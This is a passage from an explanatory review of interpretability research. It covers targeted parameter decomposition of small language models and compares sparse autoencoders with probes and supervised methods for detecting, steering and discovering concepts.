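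The penalty also keeps unrelated computation out of the subcomponents. If the model uses some part of its weights for French but never for CSS, a subcomponent containing that part would have to fire on French text and be penalized. The penalty doesn't apply to the catch-all, so the French part ends up there.

A computation that both CSS and other text require has to stay in a subcomponent, because the adversary would remove it from the catch-all on the target. That subcomponent then fires on the background as well. The contrastive SAE in SCALPEL has a separate block for shared latents, but here the shared subcomponents are mixed with the target's others, and the researcher has to separate them afterwards. One advantage is that the background can contain target examples. The Pile, the text collection that supplied the background, contains CSS, and a CSS subcomponent can fire on that text too,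 which raises the penalty somewhat.

Each training step takes an equal-sized batch from each stream and sums the gradients. Vigouroux and Sharkey doubled the penalty on the background because fewer subcomponents fire there. They note that other proportions might work better.

### One target input, then three

In the five-input network with an identity matrix in the middle, the result depends on the target. A full decomposition finds five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the identity matrix.

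With input 2 as the only target, the targeted method finds one subcomponent in each matrix. The subcomponent in the first matrix is close to the one that the full decomposition finds for input 2. The subcomponent in the identity matrix passes on only the pattern that represents input 2, so it both reads and writes (0.31, 0.95). The rest of the identity matrix goes into the catch-all, which reads zero from that pattern, so the adversary can remove it without changing the output for input 2.

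This subcomponent is also active on some other inputs. Input 1 reaches the identity matrix as (1, 0). The subcomponent reads 0.31 from it and writes about (0.10, 0.29), and the catch-all supplies the remaining (0.90, −0.29). Removing the subcomponent would change the matrix's output for input 1 too, because the two patterns overlap and the matrix passes both through the same two dimensions.

When the target contains inputs 1, 2 and 3, their patterns point in three directions within one plane. The subcomponents now have to pass on everything in that plane, so the method recovers the whole identity matrix, as a full decomposition would. Any two of the inputs would have been enough. A researcher who used input 2 alone would have seen only a part that copies one pattern, with no sign that the matrix copies all of them.

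Vigouroux and Sharkey compared the targeted method with full decomposition on the larger toy network, which computes 100 simple functions, one for each input. A full decomposition of its first matrix finds 100 subcomponents. With inputs 5, 10 and 15 as the target, the targeted method found exactly the three that process them, and these did not fire on the other inputs. It worked with room for as few as five subcomponents per matrix, while the full decomposition needs at least 100. It also converged in about 500 training steps instead of about 2,500.

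### Two lines of Python

No one knows the right decomposition of a language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether their results were consistent. They used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had fully decomposed. They targeted two prompts that load common Python libraries, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd".

They ran the decomposition twice with different random seeds, paired each subcomponent with its closest match in the other run, and compared the directions within each pair. The reading directions were highly similar. The writing directions also agreed well, but less so in the query and key matrices of the attention layers. This is probably because attention depends on how well queries match keys, which doesn't change if the writing directions of both matrices rotate together. Training should discourage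 such rotation, because the masks sometimes combine a new query with an original key, but some drift seems to remain.

Full decompositions of the same model are less consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in another. The average similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to copy each layer's output, reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output reached only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the inconsistency matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

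The two-prompt task is also much easier to agree on. The prompts have three tokens each and start with the same one, so they produce only five different activations at the input to any matrix: one for "import", one for each library name, and one for each "as". The subcomponents have to account for what the matrix does with those five activations, while a full decomposition has to cover everything in the Pile. But reading directions have hundreds of dimensions, too many for five activations to determine. The close agreement suggests that the background data constrain the rest, as intended.

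For the other consistency check, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on each prompt separately and compared the results with a joint decomposition on both. If the method finds real parts of the model, the joint decomposition should combine the separate ones. Of its 77 subcomponents, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only the pandas one, 32 matched both, and 8 had no strong match.

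### A model that can only write CSS

The CSS experiment tested the method on a much broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey collected CSS files from the Pile and deleted the comments, so that the decomposition would not pick up parts of the model that process English. They allowed 6,584 subcomponents, about a sixth of the number in the full decomposition, and predicted causal importance with a two-layer network instead of an eight-layer one. By their rough count of operations, the run took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition.

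It produced 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and about 90 fired on each token of CSS. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.45. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that this matches or exceeds the accuracy of the full decomposition, whose divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search. Some advantage on CSS alone is unsurprising, because the full decomposition had to account for all kinds of text.

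*Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explanatory essay from 2025, suggested building a specialised model from only the subcomponents that a narrow task needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this by deleting the catch-all and keeping the 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS from a separate collection of code, the resulting model stayed fairly close to the original, with a divergence of about 0.6. On English and every other programming language they tried, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat one likely token, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python. The success on CSS is more informative than the failures elsewhere, because a model that has lost most of its weights would probably fail at Python whichever weights it kept.

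Removing CSS from the model while keeping everything else would be a harder test. Deleting all 1,638 subcomponents would not work, because many also fire on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that fire often on CSS and rarely on the Pile in general. One helps predict units such as "px" and "em" after a number, and another predicts the hyphen after a CSS keyword. A third fires on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it seems to depend on a representation of which language the text is in. When one of these fired on a web page or a Python file, it was because the file contained a snippet of CSS.

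Ablating any one of the three made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on the other languages unchanged. This is good evidence that the method can isolate selective parts of the weights. It leaves open whether a researcher could remove all of the model's ability to write CSS, since much of that ability may lie in subcomponents that the model also uses for other text.

### Erasing and swapping completions

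Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied the method to a 12-layer model that no one had decomposed in full. The model has 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back. Using the numpy and pandas prompts again, they found 248 subcomponents.

They ablated each subcomponent in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed on the two prompts. Some subcomponents mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas, and some for both. Every one mattered for at least one prompt, which is what the penalty should achieve. They also measured the change on more than 100,000 tokens of the Pile, leaving out passages that contained the prompts. To catch rare side effects, they looked at the 99th percentile of the change, which only 1% of tokens exceed. The subcomponents specific to one prompt had very little effect on the Pile. Some of the shared ones had larger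 effects, including subcomponents that fire at the start of every line.

For comparison, they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, with no background data and no catch-all. This also reproduced the model's output on the prompts, but ablating any of the subcomponents badly damaged its output on other text. Because the comparison removes the background data and the catch-all together, it doesn't separate their effects. It would be hard to use either alone, however, because background data without a catch-all would require splitting everything the model does, and a catch-all without background data would leave the stray values in place.

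Ablating the subcomponents specific to one prompt stopped the model from producing that prompt's completion ("np" or "pd"), while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an even smaller edit, which destroyed a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German by adjusting a single number, the strength of one German-related subcomponent. That edit requires an existing decomposition that contains a suitable subcomponent, whereas the targeted method starts from the examples.

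Subcomponents are trained to be cleanly ablatable, so successful erasure partly confirms that training worked. Swapping two completions is a stricter test because the subcomponents are not trained for it. If one subcomponent turns "numpy" into "np" and another turns "pandas" into "pd", swapping their output directions should make the model complete each prompt with the other's abbreviation.

The exchanged directions also need rescaling. Suppose the numpy subcomponent reads 2 on the numpy prompt and the pandas subcomponent reads 4 on the pandas prompt. The pandas subcomponent then normally contributes 4 times its writing direction, so the researcher has to double that direction when moving it to the numpy subcomponent to get the same contribution.

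Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents in the same layer, one in the attention value matrix and one in the MLP. The value matrix copies information from the library name to the last token. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence was below 0.1, and the model still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. These were the only two pairs they tried, so they did not pick the result from many attempts.

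The swap is the strongest evidence that these subcomponents take part in the computation. But it involves only two short, memorised phrases that each end in a fixed token, which is about the easiest kind of knowledge to edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that removing facts about the world would require choosing both the target data and the edits more carefully.

### Merged subcomponents

The two Python prompts activated 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the four-layer model. The targeted decomposition of the model on those prompts had only 77 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to the narrow data, which allow the method to merge subcomponents that do different things.

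Suppose two subcomponents of one matrix always fire together on the target, and the first always reads 2 while the second always reads 3. Their combined output is always 2*u*₁ + 3*u*₂, which a single subcomponent can write. The penalty is then lower because only one subcomponent has to fire. On other text the two might fire separately, but the catch-all can correct for the difference.

Five subcomponents are enough to reproduce any matrix's output on the five activations. The model has 24 matrices, so 120 subcomponents would always be enough for these prompts, however many separate parts the model really uses. The total of 77 therefore reflects how little the prompts vary more than how simple the computation is.

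Merging matters little if a researcher wants to erase a completion, because the merged subcomponent still contains what has to be removed. It matters more if the researcher wants to know how the model arrives at "np", because a merged subcomponent may combine recognising Python, copying the library name and several other steps. More varied target data should separate these steps, but will also bring in more subcomponents unrelated to the question. Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing examples that vary in the respects the researcher wants to tell apart and activate as little else as possible. Choosing such examples requires some idea in advance of what the parts might be.

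### Duplicates in the catch-all

A network may have two parts that can each do the same job alone. If both push the probability of "np" close to 1, keeping only one reproduces the output and halves the penalty. The adversary cannot expose the omission, because adding or removing the spare part changes almost nothing while the other is present. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* raised this as an open question for parameter decomposition in general. The problem is more serious for the targeted method, which leaves the spare part in a catch-all that no one examines. A researcher trying to make a model forget something could delete every subcomponent the method found without removing the knowledge.

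Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for hidden duplicates. They ablated a subcomponent from the full model, then from a reduced model containing only the active subcomponents. A duplicate in the catch-all should compensate for the ablation in the full model but not in the reduced one. They flagged a subcomponent when ablating it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

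To check the test, they trained a small network with two attention layers to copy a number from one position to the next. During training they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each learned to do the whole task by itself, giving the network a known duplicate. The decomposition missed many of the duplicated parts, and the test flagged them.

On the 12-layer model, the test found no sign of missing duplicates for the numpy and pandas prompts. The erasure experiment is more direct evidence, since any effective duplicate would have preserved the completions. On CSS, the test flagged some subcomponents, so the 1,638 are probably not everything the model uses to predict CSS. The test is informative for only a small fraction of subcomponents, because most ablations either have too little effect on the reduced model or already disrupt the full one, so the real number of duplicates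 could be considerably higher.

### The size of the models

The largest model in these experiments is about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Vigouroux and Sharkey present the targeted method partly as a way to study larger models before it is feasible to decompose them fully, and the 12-layer model is a modest example of that.

*Weights Read and Write Features* decomposed models roughly a hundred times as large, but it did not restrict the decomposition to a target or split all the matrices of the larger models together. It is still unknown how well targeting works at that size. Compute should grow more slowly with model size for a narrow target than for a full decomposition, since the number of subcomponents depends on the target. But every training step still has to run the whole model several times, on background text as well as on the target. Larger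 models may also contain more duplicates.

### What the researcher supplies

Vigouroux and Sharkey also use "unsupervised" to contrast their method with most methods for editing knowledge, which require the researcher to specify a fact. Their loss compares the model's whole prediction with the original one, so unlike pruning for a chosen word, it does not single out "np" or any other answer. The targeted method could in principle reveal something the model does on CSS files that no one had thought to look for.

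The result still depends heavily on the choice of examples. Adding one input to the toy network's target changed the result from a part that copies one pattern to a part that copies everything. In the CSS experiment, the researchers identified the files by their language labels and removed the comments because they already knew that comments would bring in English. The numpy and pandas prompts differ by one word, so sorting the subcomponents by which prompt they affect amounts to labelling them after training.

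The claim is therefore a fair description of the loss, which does not specify a concept or behaviour for any subcomponent to match. It is less accurate for the experiments as a whole, because the researchers knew which completions they wanted to edit, chose two prompts that isolated those completions, and selected the subcomponents by their effects on those prompts.

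## Known concepts: how the two approaches compare

A researcher who knows which concept to study can fit a component to labelled examples of it, or look for a matching component in a dictionary that an algorithm has learned. Since 2025, several groups have tested both options on the same concepts. The methods that use labels have usually done better, but the margin depends heavily on how the researcher picks a component from the dictionary.

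### Detecting 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons. It covered two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were automatically generated descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, so each one came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 passages containing it, and the researchers combined these with 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses to make 144 labelled examples. They tested on about 72 further passages, including some that used a related word in a different sense.

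The measure of detection was AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The plain SAE method used the concept's own latent to score passages and used no labels. A variant, SAE-A, tried every latent in the dictionary on the 144 labelled examples and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

| Method | What it learns from the labels | Average AUROC |
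|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | A direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | A direction | 0.940 |
| Prompting a language model | Nothing | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | Which latent to use | 0.917 |
| Word counts | A weight for each word | 0.914 |
| SAE | Nothing | 0.695 |

Using labels to choose the latent closed about 90% of the gap between the plain SAE and the difference of means. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but it was often not the one whose description matched the concept.

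The word-count classifier scored 0.914 without using the model's activations, so a high score on this test does not show that a component captures much beyond vocabulary. The passages with the concept and the ordinary responses also came from different language models, so a classifier could partly rely on differences in style.

The gap between the methods widened when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 passages without the concept, so only about 1% of the test passages contained it. In the earlier layer of the smaller model, the F₁ score of the difference of means fell from 0.918 to 0.711, and the plain SAE's fell from 0.765 to 0.281.

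### Exemplar partitioning

SAE-A needs labels only to choose a latent, so any dictionary could take the SAE's place. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried one that requires no gradient-based training. The method subtracts a typical activation from every activation and rescales the result to length one. It then goes through the activations in order. The first becomes the exemplar of a region, and each later one joins the region of the nearest exemplar if it is close enough, or otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region.

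Suppose an activation must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to an exemplar to join its region, and the first exemplar is (1, 0). The activation (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 and joins the region, while (0, 1) has a similarity of 0 and starts a new one. The process stops when a full batch of 16,384 activations produces no new regions. The researcher sets the similarity threshold, and the number of regions then depends on the data.

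Rumbelow detected a concept by choosing a region with SAE-A's rule and the same 144 examples, then scoring each token by its similarity to the average of the region's members. This resembles a difference of means, except that the algorithm selects the group to average. The method reached 0.937 in the later layer of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for a probe. Rumbelow built the dictionary from 3.6 million tokens, about a thousandth of the number used to train the SAE.

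That score is the best of ten versions, which differed in region size and in whether the detector used the average or the exemplar. The worst scored 0.832. Word counts reached 0.931 in this layer, so the test leaves little room to show that one dictionary is better than another. Still, the result suggests that a dictionary can do well on this test without learning to reconstruct activations.

The method is limited as a general tool because it assigns each activation to a single region, which depends largely on the activation's strongest features. If the activations for colour words change only slightly when the word is French, "rouge" and "red" will share a region until the regions become very small. Even then, French red and French blue will have separate regions, and no single region will represent French in general.

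### Few labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

An SAE might be most useful when labels are scarce or unreliable, because its latents narrow the set of directions a classifier has to search. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

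With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probes will win by luck. The researchers therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding a method can lower the average if that method sometimes gets the best validation score by chance.

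Harder conditions did not change the result. The researchers cut training examples to as few as two and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score did not improve. The researchers also tested deliberately wrong labels and unfamiliar test inputs. Validation data would have been misleading in these cases, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar inputs.

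The task of detecting the phrase "living room", with French translations as the unfamiliar inputs, shows why. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it fired on the English phrase but never on the French one. An automatic description such as "mentions of living rooms" does not indicate that the latent misses the French phrase.

Earlier researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when the probes used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. The latter figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

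A latent did better than logistic regression in one case. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. Logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels, while the latent's direction came from unlabelled text. A probe could still expose the faulty labels, because many of the sentences it rejected despite their "grammatical" label were in fact ungrammatical.

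In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a safety-relevant task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They focused mainly on prompts unlike the training examples. SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and required little compute. The team cited this result and parallel work as its reasons for giving basic SAE research lower priority.

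### Steering towards a named concept

AxBench also tested steering. Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make the answers include an unrelated concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

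| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Telling the model to include the concept worked best for steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, as one would expect from a direction trained only to separate two groups. SAE-A was far better than the plain SAE at detection but no better at steering.

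Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. Training aims to find a direction that, when added, makes the model more likely to produce the passages that contain the concept. Projecting an activation onto the same direction detects the concept. ReFT-r1 matched the probe at detection and did more than twice as well as the difference of means at steering. Training a direction on its effect therefore seems to matter more for steering than having labels.

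### Choosing latents by what they do

The same idea can help in choosing a latent from a finished dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed an output score, which measures whether turning up a latent makes the model predict the words that the latent's direction favours. Latents that respond to a clear pattern in the input often have a low output score. Discarding low-scoring latents improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with some supervised methods. This filter needs no labelled examples of the concept.

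Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, added labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure both selects latents and gives them new names:

1. For each latent and each post, calculate the share of tokens on which the latent fires.
2. Predict that the post has a given tag if this share is above a threshold.
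3. Compare the predictions with the real tags, and keep the threshold that gives the best match.
4. Discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and name each latent after its tag.

They measured the match with a modified F₁ score. Let *TP* be the number of tagged posts that the latent correctly identifies, *FP* the number of untagged posts that it wrongly identifies, and *FN* the number of tagged posts that it misses:

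match = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *w* × *FP* + *FN*)

With *w* = 1, this is the ordinary F₁ score, which depends on how common the tag is. Jørgensen and Hansen set *w* to the value that makes every tag count as if it appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10. Suppose a latent identifies 60 of 100 tagged posts and also picks out 10 untagged posts. Its ordinary F₁ score is 0.71, but its modified score is 0.46. The heavier penalty favours latents and thresholds that pick out posts mainly about a topic, because a post that only mentions baseball, for example, may not have the baseball tag.

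The selected latents were tested on two layers of Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's scoring. In several cases, steering was about as good as AxBench's result for LoRA, though still worse than prompting. SAEs did nearly as well as prompting when scored only on whether the answer included the concept. These results came mostly from matching latents to the tags, and the output score contributed little. The selected latents also steered better than random ones under their original automatic names, so the improvement did not come only from better names.

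This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not start with fixed concepts. Their procedure searches all the tags and keeps the 50 that the dictionary matches best, so it may leave out the concept a researcher needs. AxBench tested steering towards concepts specified in advance. The tags were also simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but its figure came from AxBench's concepts.

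Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. According to Wu and colleagues, AxBench chose a separate strength for each concept too, although Jørgensen and Hansen described it as using one strength for all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength on more answers, which may have helped a little. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs, so the result may not apply to other models and dictionaries.

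Using more latents does not reliably improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking latents on three tasks and finds no consistent improvement with any of them as more latents are added, because later additions often had little effect or worked against the earlier ones.

### Searching a dictionary for one concept

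In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) used the image generator SDXL-Turbo to study the case where the concept is fixed. The method starts with generated images of 20 kinds of object, such as horses. A separate model outlines the object in each image to label each patch as inside or outside it. An existing SAE then encodes the patches.

The method ranks latents by their share of the total latent activation inside the chosen object minus their share inside the other objects, whereas SCALPEL uses a selectivity ratio. A latent with 10% of the activation on horses and 4% on other objects scores 0.06, while one with 1% on horses and none elsewhere scores 0.01. The ranking therefore favours latents that account for much of the concept's activation over weak ones that fire only on that concept.

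To choose how many latents to use, the method first trains a classifier on all of them to distinguish patches inside the object from those outside. It then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked latents, up to 64, that reaches 95% of that classifier's accuracy. To set the strength for removing the object, it trains a probe on the original activations and chooses the weakest edit after which the probe still detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. This requires only stored activations, whereas some searches generate images for every setting.

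Baker scored removal by averaging how often the object disappeared from images of it and how often other objects remained recognisable. The new method scored 0.833 without generating images to tune its strength. SAeUron, an earlier method that generates images for each combination of settings, scored 0.960 but needed about 9,000 times as much computation to choose its latents. With tuning, the new method reached 0.911, but its advantage in computation fell to only about eightfold. Its best result for inserting objects also required this tuning. Without it, two older methods for selecting latents did almost as well as the new one, using almost the same amount of computation.

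### Finding the variable a network computes with

Showing that a component detects a concept or can steer the network towards it does not show whether the network uses that component to compute its answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding components that the network does use. Each task came with a hypothesis about an intermediate value, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. The researchers copied each proposed component's value between inputs and scored the result by interchange intervention accuracy.

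Alignment search learned new directions for this purpose, while for neurons and SAE latents the researchers trained a mask to select which ones to copy. Both kinds of training used the same hypothesis and the same pairs of inputs, so selecting SAE latents used as much label information as alignment search did. The figures below are percentages of predicted answers averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

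| Variable | Model | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carrying a one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

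The whole-activation column shows the results of copying the entire activation. On the continent task, half the prompts ask about a different attribute of the city, such as its country, and those answers should not change. Copying the entire activation does poorly because it changes the country along with the continent.

Alignment search did best on most tasks. SAE latents were generally no better than neurons and often worse, although SAEs were developed because of polysemantic neurons. In the best layer, copying the whole activation transferred the position of the answer better than SAE latents did. One exception to alignment search's lead was the answer itself on science questions, where it reached 94% in Gemma's best layer and selected neurons reached 99%.

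The carry results were weak for every method, and in Gemma they were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it in a way these methods cannot isolate. Sutter and colleagues' later ablations in Llama, described above, favour the first explanation.

Mueller and colleagues left the benchmark open to new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear maps. Such maps can also fit false hypotheses, so the improvements need to be checked with the controls described earlier, such as testing the same map on an untrained network. The benchmark's hidden test data offer some protection. On the name task, for example, they include names absent from the public data.

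SAEs trained on sentences from a single task did much better than the benchmark's SAEs in Makelov and colleagues' 2025 experiments, nearly matching a supervised dictionary. The benchmark used public SAEs trained on general text, which may explain part of the difference.

### Removing German with one number

Weight subcomponents have had fewer tests of this kind. In the August 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, a researcher removed German from the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, and compared the method with LoRA. The aim was to make the model's predictions of German no better than random guessing while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. Changing the strength of one German-related subcomponent achieved this with about four tokens of German training text, while two versions of LoRA each needed 32.

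In the better of the two solutions training found, the strength became negative, so the subcomponent pushed the model away from its usual predictions instead of having no effect. The researcher mistakenly penalised side effects only on English. The LoRA edits usually seriously damaged performance in French, Spanish and Italian. The single-subcomponent edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged but damaged Italian, apparently because the subcomponent also fires on Italian text.

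The researcher had first adjusted 16 subcomponents together, but this also damaged other languages, and LoRA overtook it as the amount of German text increased. The automatic descriptions then showed that most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general and only one to German alone. These descriptions helped the researcher find a better edit. LoRA does not provide components that can be read this way.

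The researcher acknowledged that counting only the four tokens is "cheating" in a sense, because the decomposition and the descriptions that identified the subcomponent had already used a great deal of German text. The comparison shows that an edit can need very little new data once the decomposition exists, but not that the whole process needs less data than LoRA. The researcher did not test an SAE, partly because its directions belong to activations and have no obvious equivalent as an edit to the weights.

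### Labels, training costs and the quality of the dictionary

The number of labels varies between these comparisons, and sometimes between methods in the same comparison. On AxBench, the probe, SAE-A and exemplar partitioning all used 144 examples per concept, while the plain SAE used none. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure used large collections of tagged posts, with at least 50 posts for each tag, but AxBench's LoRA was trained on only 72 passages per concept.

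The two approaches differ even more in what they need for training. By Wu and colleagues' figures, generating labelled examples costs less than a cent for one AxBench concept and would cost less than $140 for all 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Training the SAE took 4 billion tokens, and someone still had to name its latents.

A better dictionary might have performed better in any of these studies. AxBench studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B using SAEs trained on the original model. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor performance partly to the automatic feature descriptions, which tend to identify individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

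Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer designs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for other tasks. Smith and colleagues saw a larger effect from changing the training text. In their work on harmful prompts, SAEs trained on chat data closed about half the gap to linear probes.

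Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a small advantage over a probe. If a concept has a clear direction and the researcher has good labels, a probe can find that direction without a dictionary. An SAE's failure to beat a probe is therefore only weak evidence that the SAE has learned the wrong directions. The benchmark results for locating variables count more against SAEs, because SAE latents did no better than neurons when both were used with the same labels.

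## Unknown concepts: what automatic discovery has found

The main reason to train a dictionary without labels is that it may reveal something nobody thought to label, and tests that start from a named concept don't measure this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones, and that this difference explains why SAEs have done well in some studies and badly in others.

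### Concepts as inputs and outputs

Detection and steering take a concept as input, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", whereas discovery produces one as output, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that headlines mentioning it get more clicks.

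A dictionary supplies a list of candidate concepts short enough to search, which a probe or a prompt does not. Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. For example, a latent that fires on only half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can lead a researcher to consider surprise as an answer. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the latent.

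This check catches false discoveries but not omissions. If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, perhaps because the concept contributes little to the reconstruction, no later test will reveal that the concept is missing.

One of their two main examples comes from earlier research on how a language model writes rhyming couplets. The model wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Interventions confirmed this. The researchers chose the task but did not have to guess beforehand that the model plans its rhymes. A latent for animals in general would have been too broad to show that the model had planned the word "rabbit".

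### Hypotheses about text

The other main example comes from the same five researchers. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for concepts that predict clicks on headlines, ratings of restaurants and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Their SAEs read embeddings of whole texts, so the discoveries are about the texts and not about how a network works. The method has three steps:

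1. Train an SAE with roughly a thousand latents on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the target, such as clicks, from the latents. A penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjust it until the chosen number of latents remains.
3. Show a language model texts on which a latent fires strongly and weakly, and ask for a concept that separates them. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best predicts which texts activate the latent strongly.

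The result is useful only if the description predicts the target as well as the latent does. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by a separation score, the difference between the target's average with and without the concept. If 60% of headlines that mention surprise beat an alternative headline, compared with 44% of other headlines, the score is 0.16. They prove that the description's score and the latent's score differ by at most

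(1 − *m*)/*q*

Here *m* is the smaller of two proportions: how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the latent fires. Similarly, *q* is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share on which the latent does not fire, both of which are usually close to 1. If *m* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, the limit is 0.22, so if a latent scores 0.3, its description must score at least 0.08. The confirmed headline concepts mostly scored between 0.09 and 0.16, so this guarantee is weak and the descriptions still needed testing.

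For the test, a language model labelled new texts using only the descriptions. Movva and colleagues then put all 20 concepts for each data set into one regression and counted the statistically significant ones, using a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. They compared the method with NLParam, which trains a network to predict the target and describes the network's units; BERTopic, which groups similar texts into topics; and HypoGeniC, which asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

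| Method | Significant on headlines | On restaurant reviews | On speeches | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

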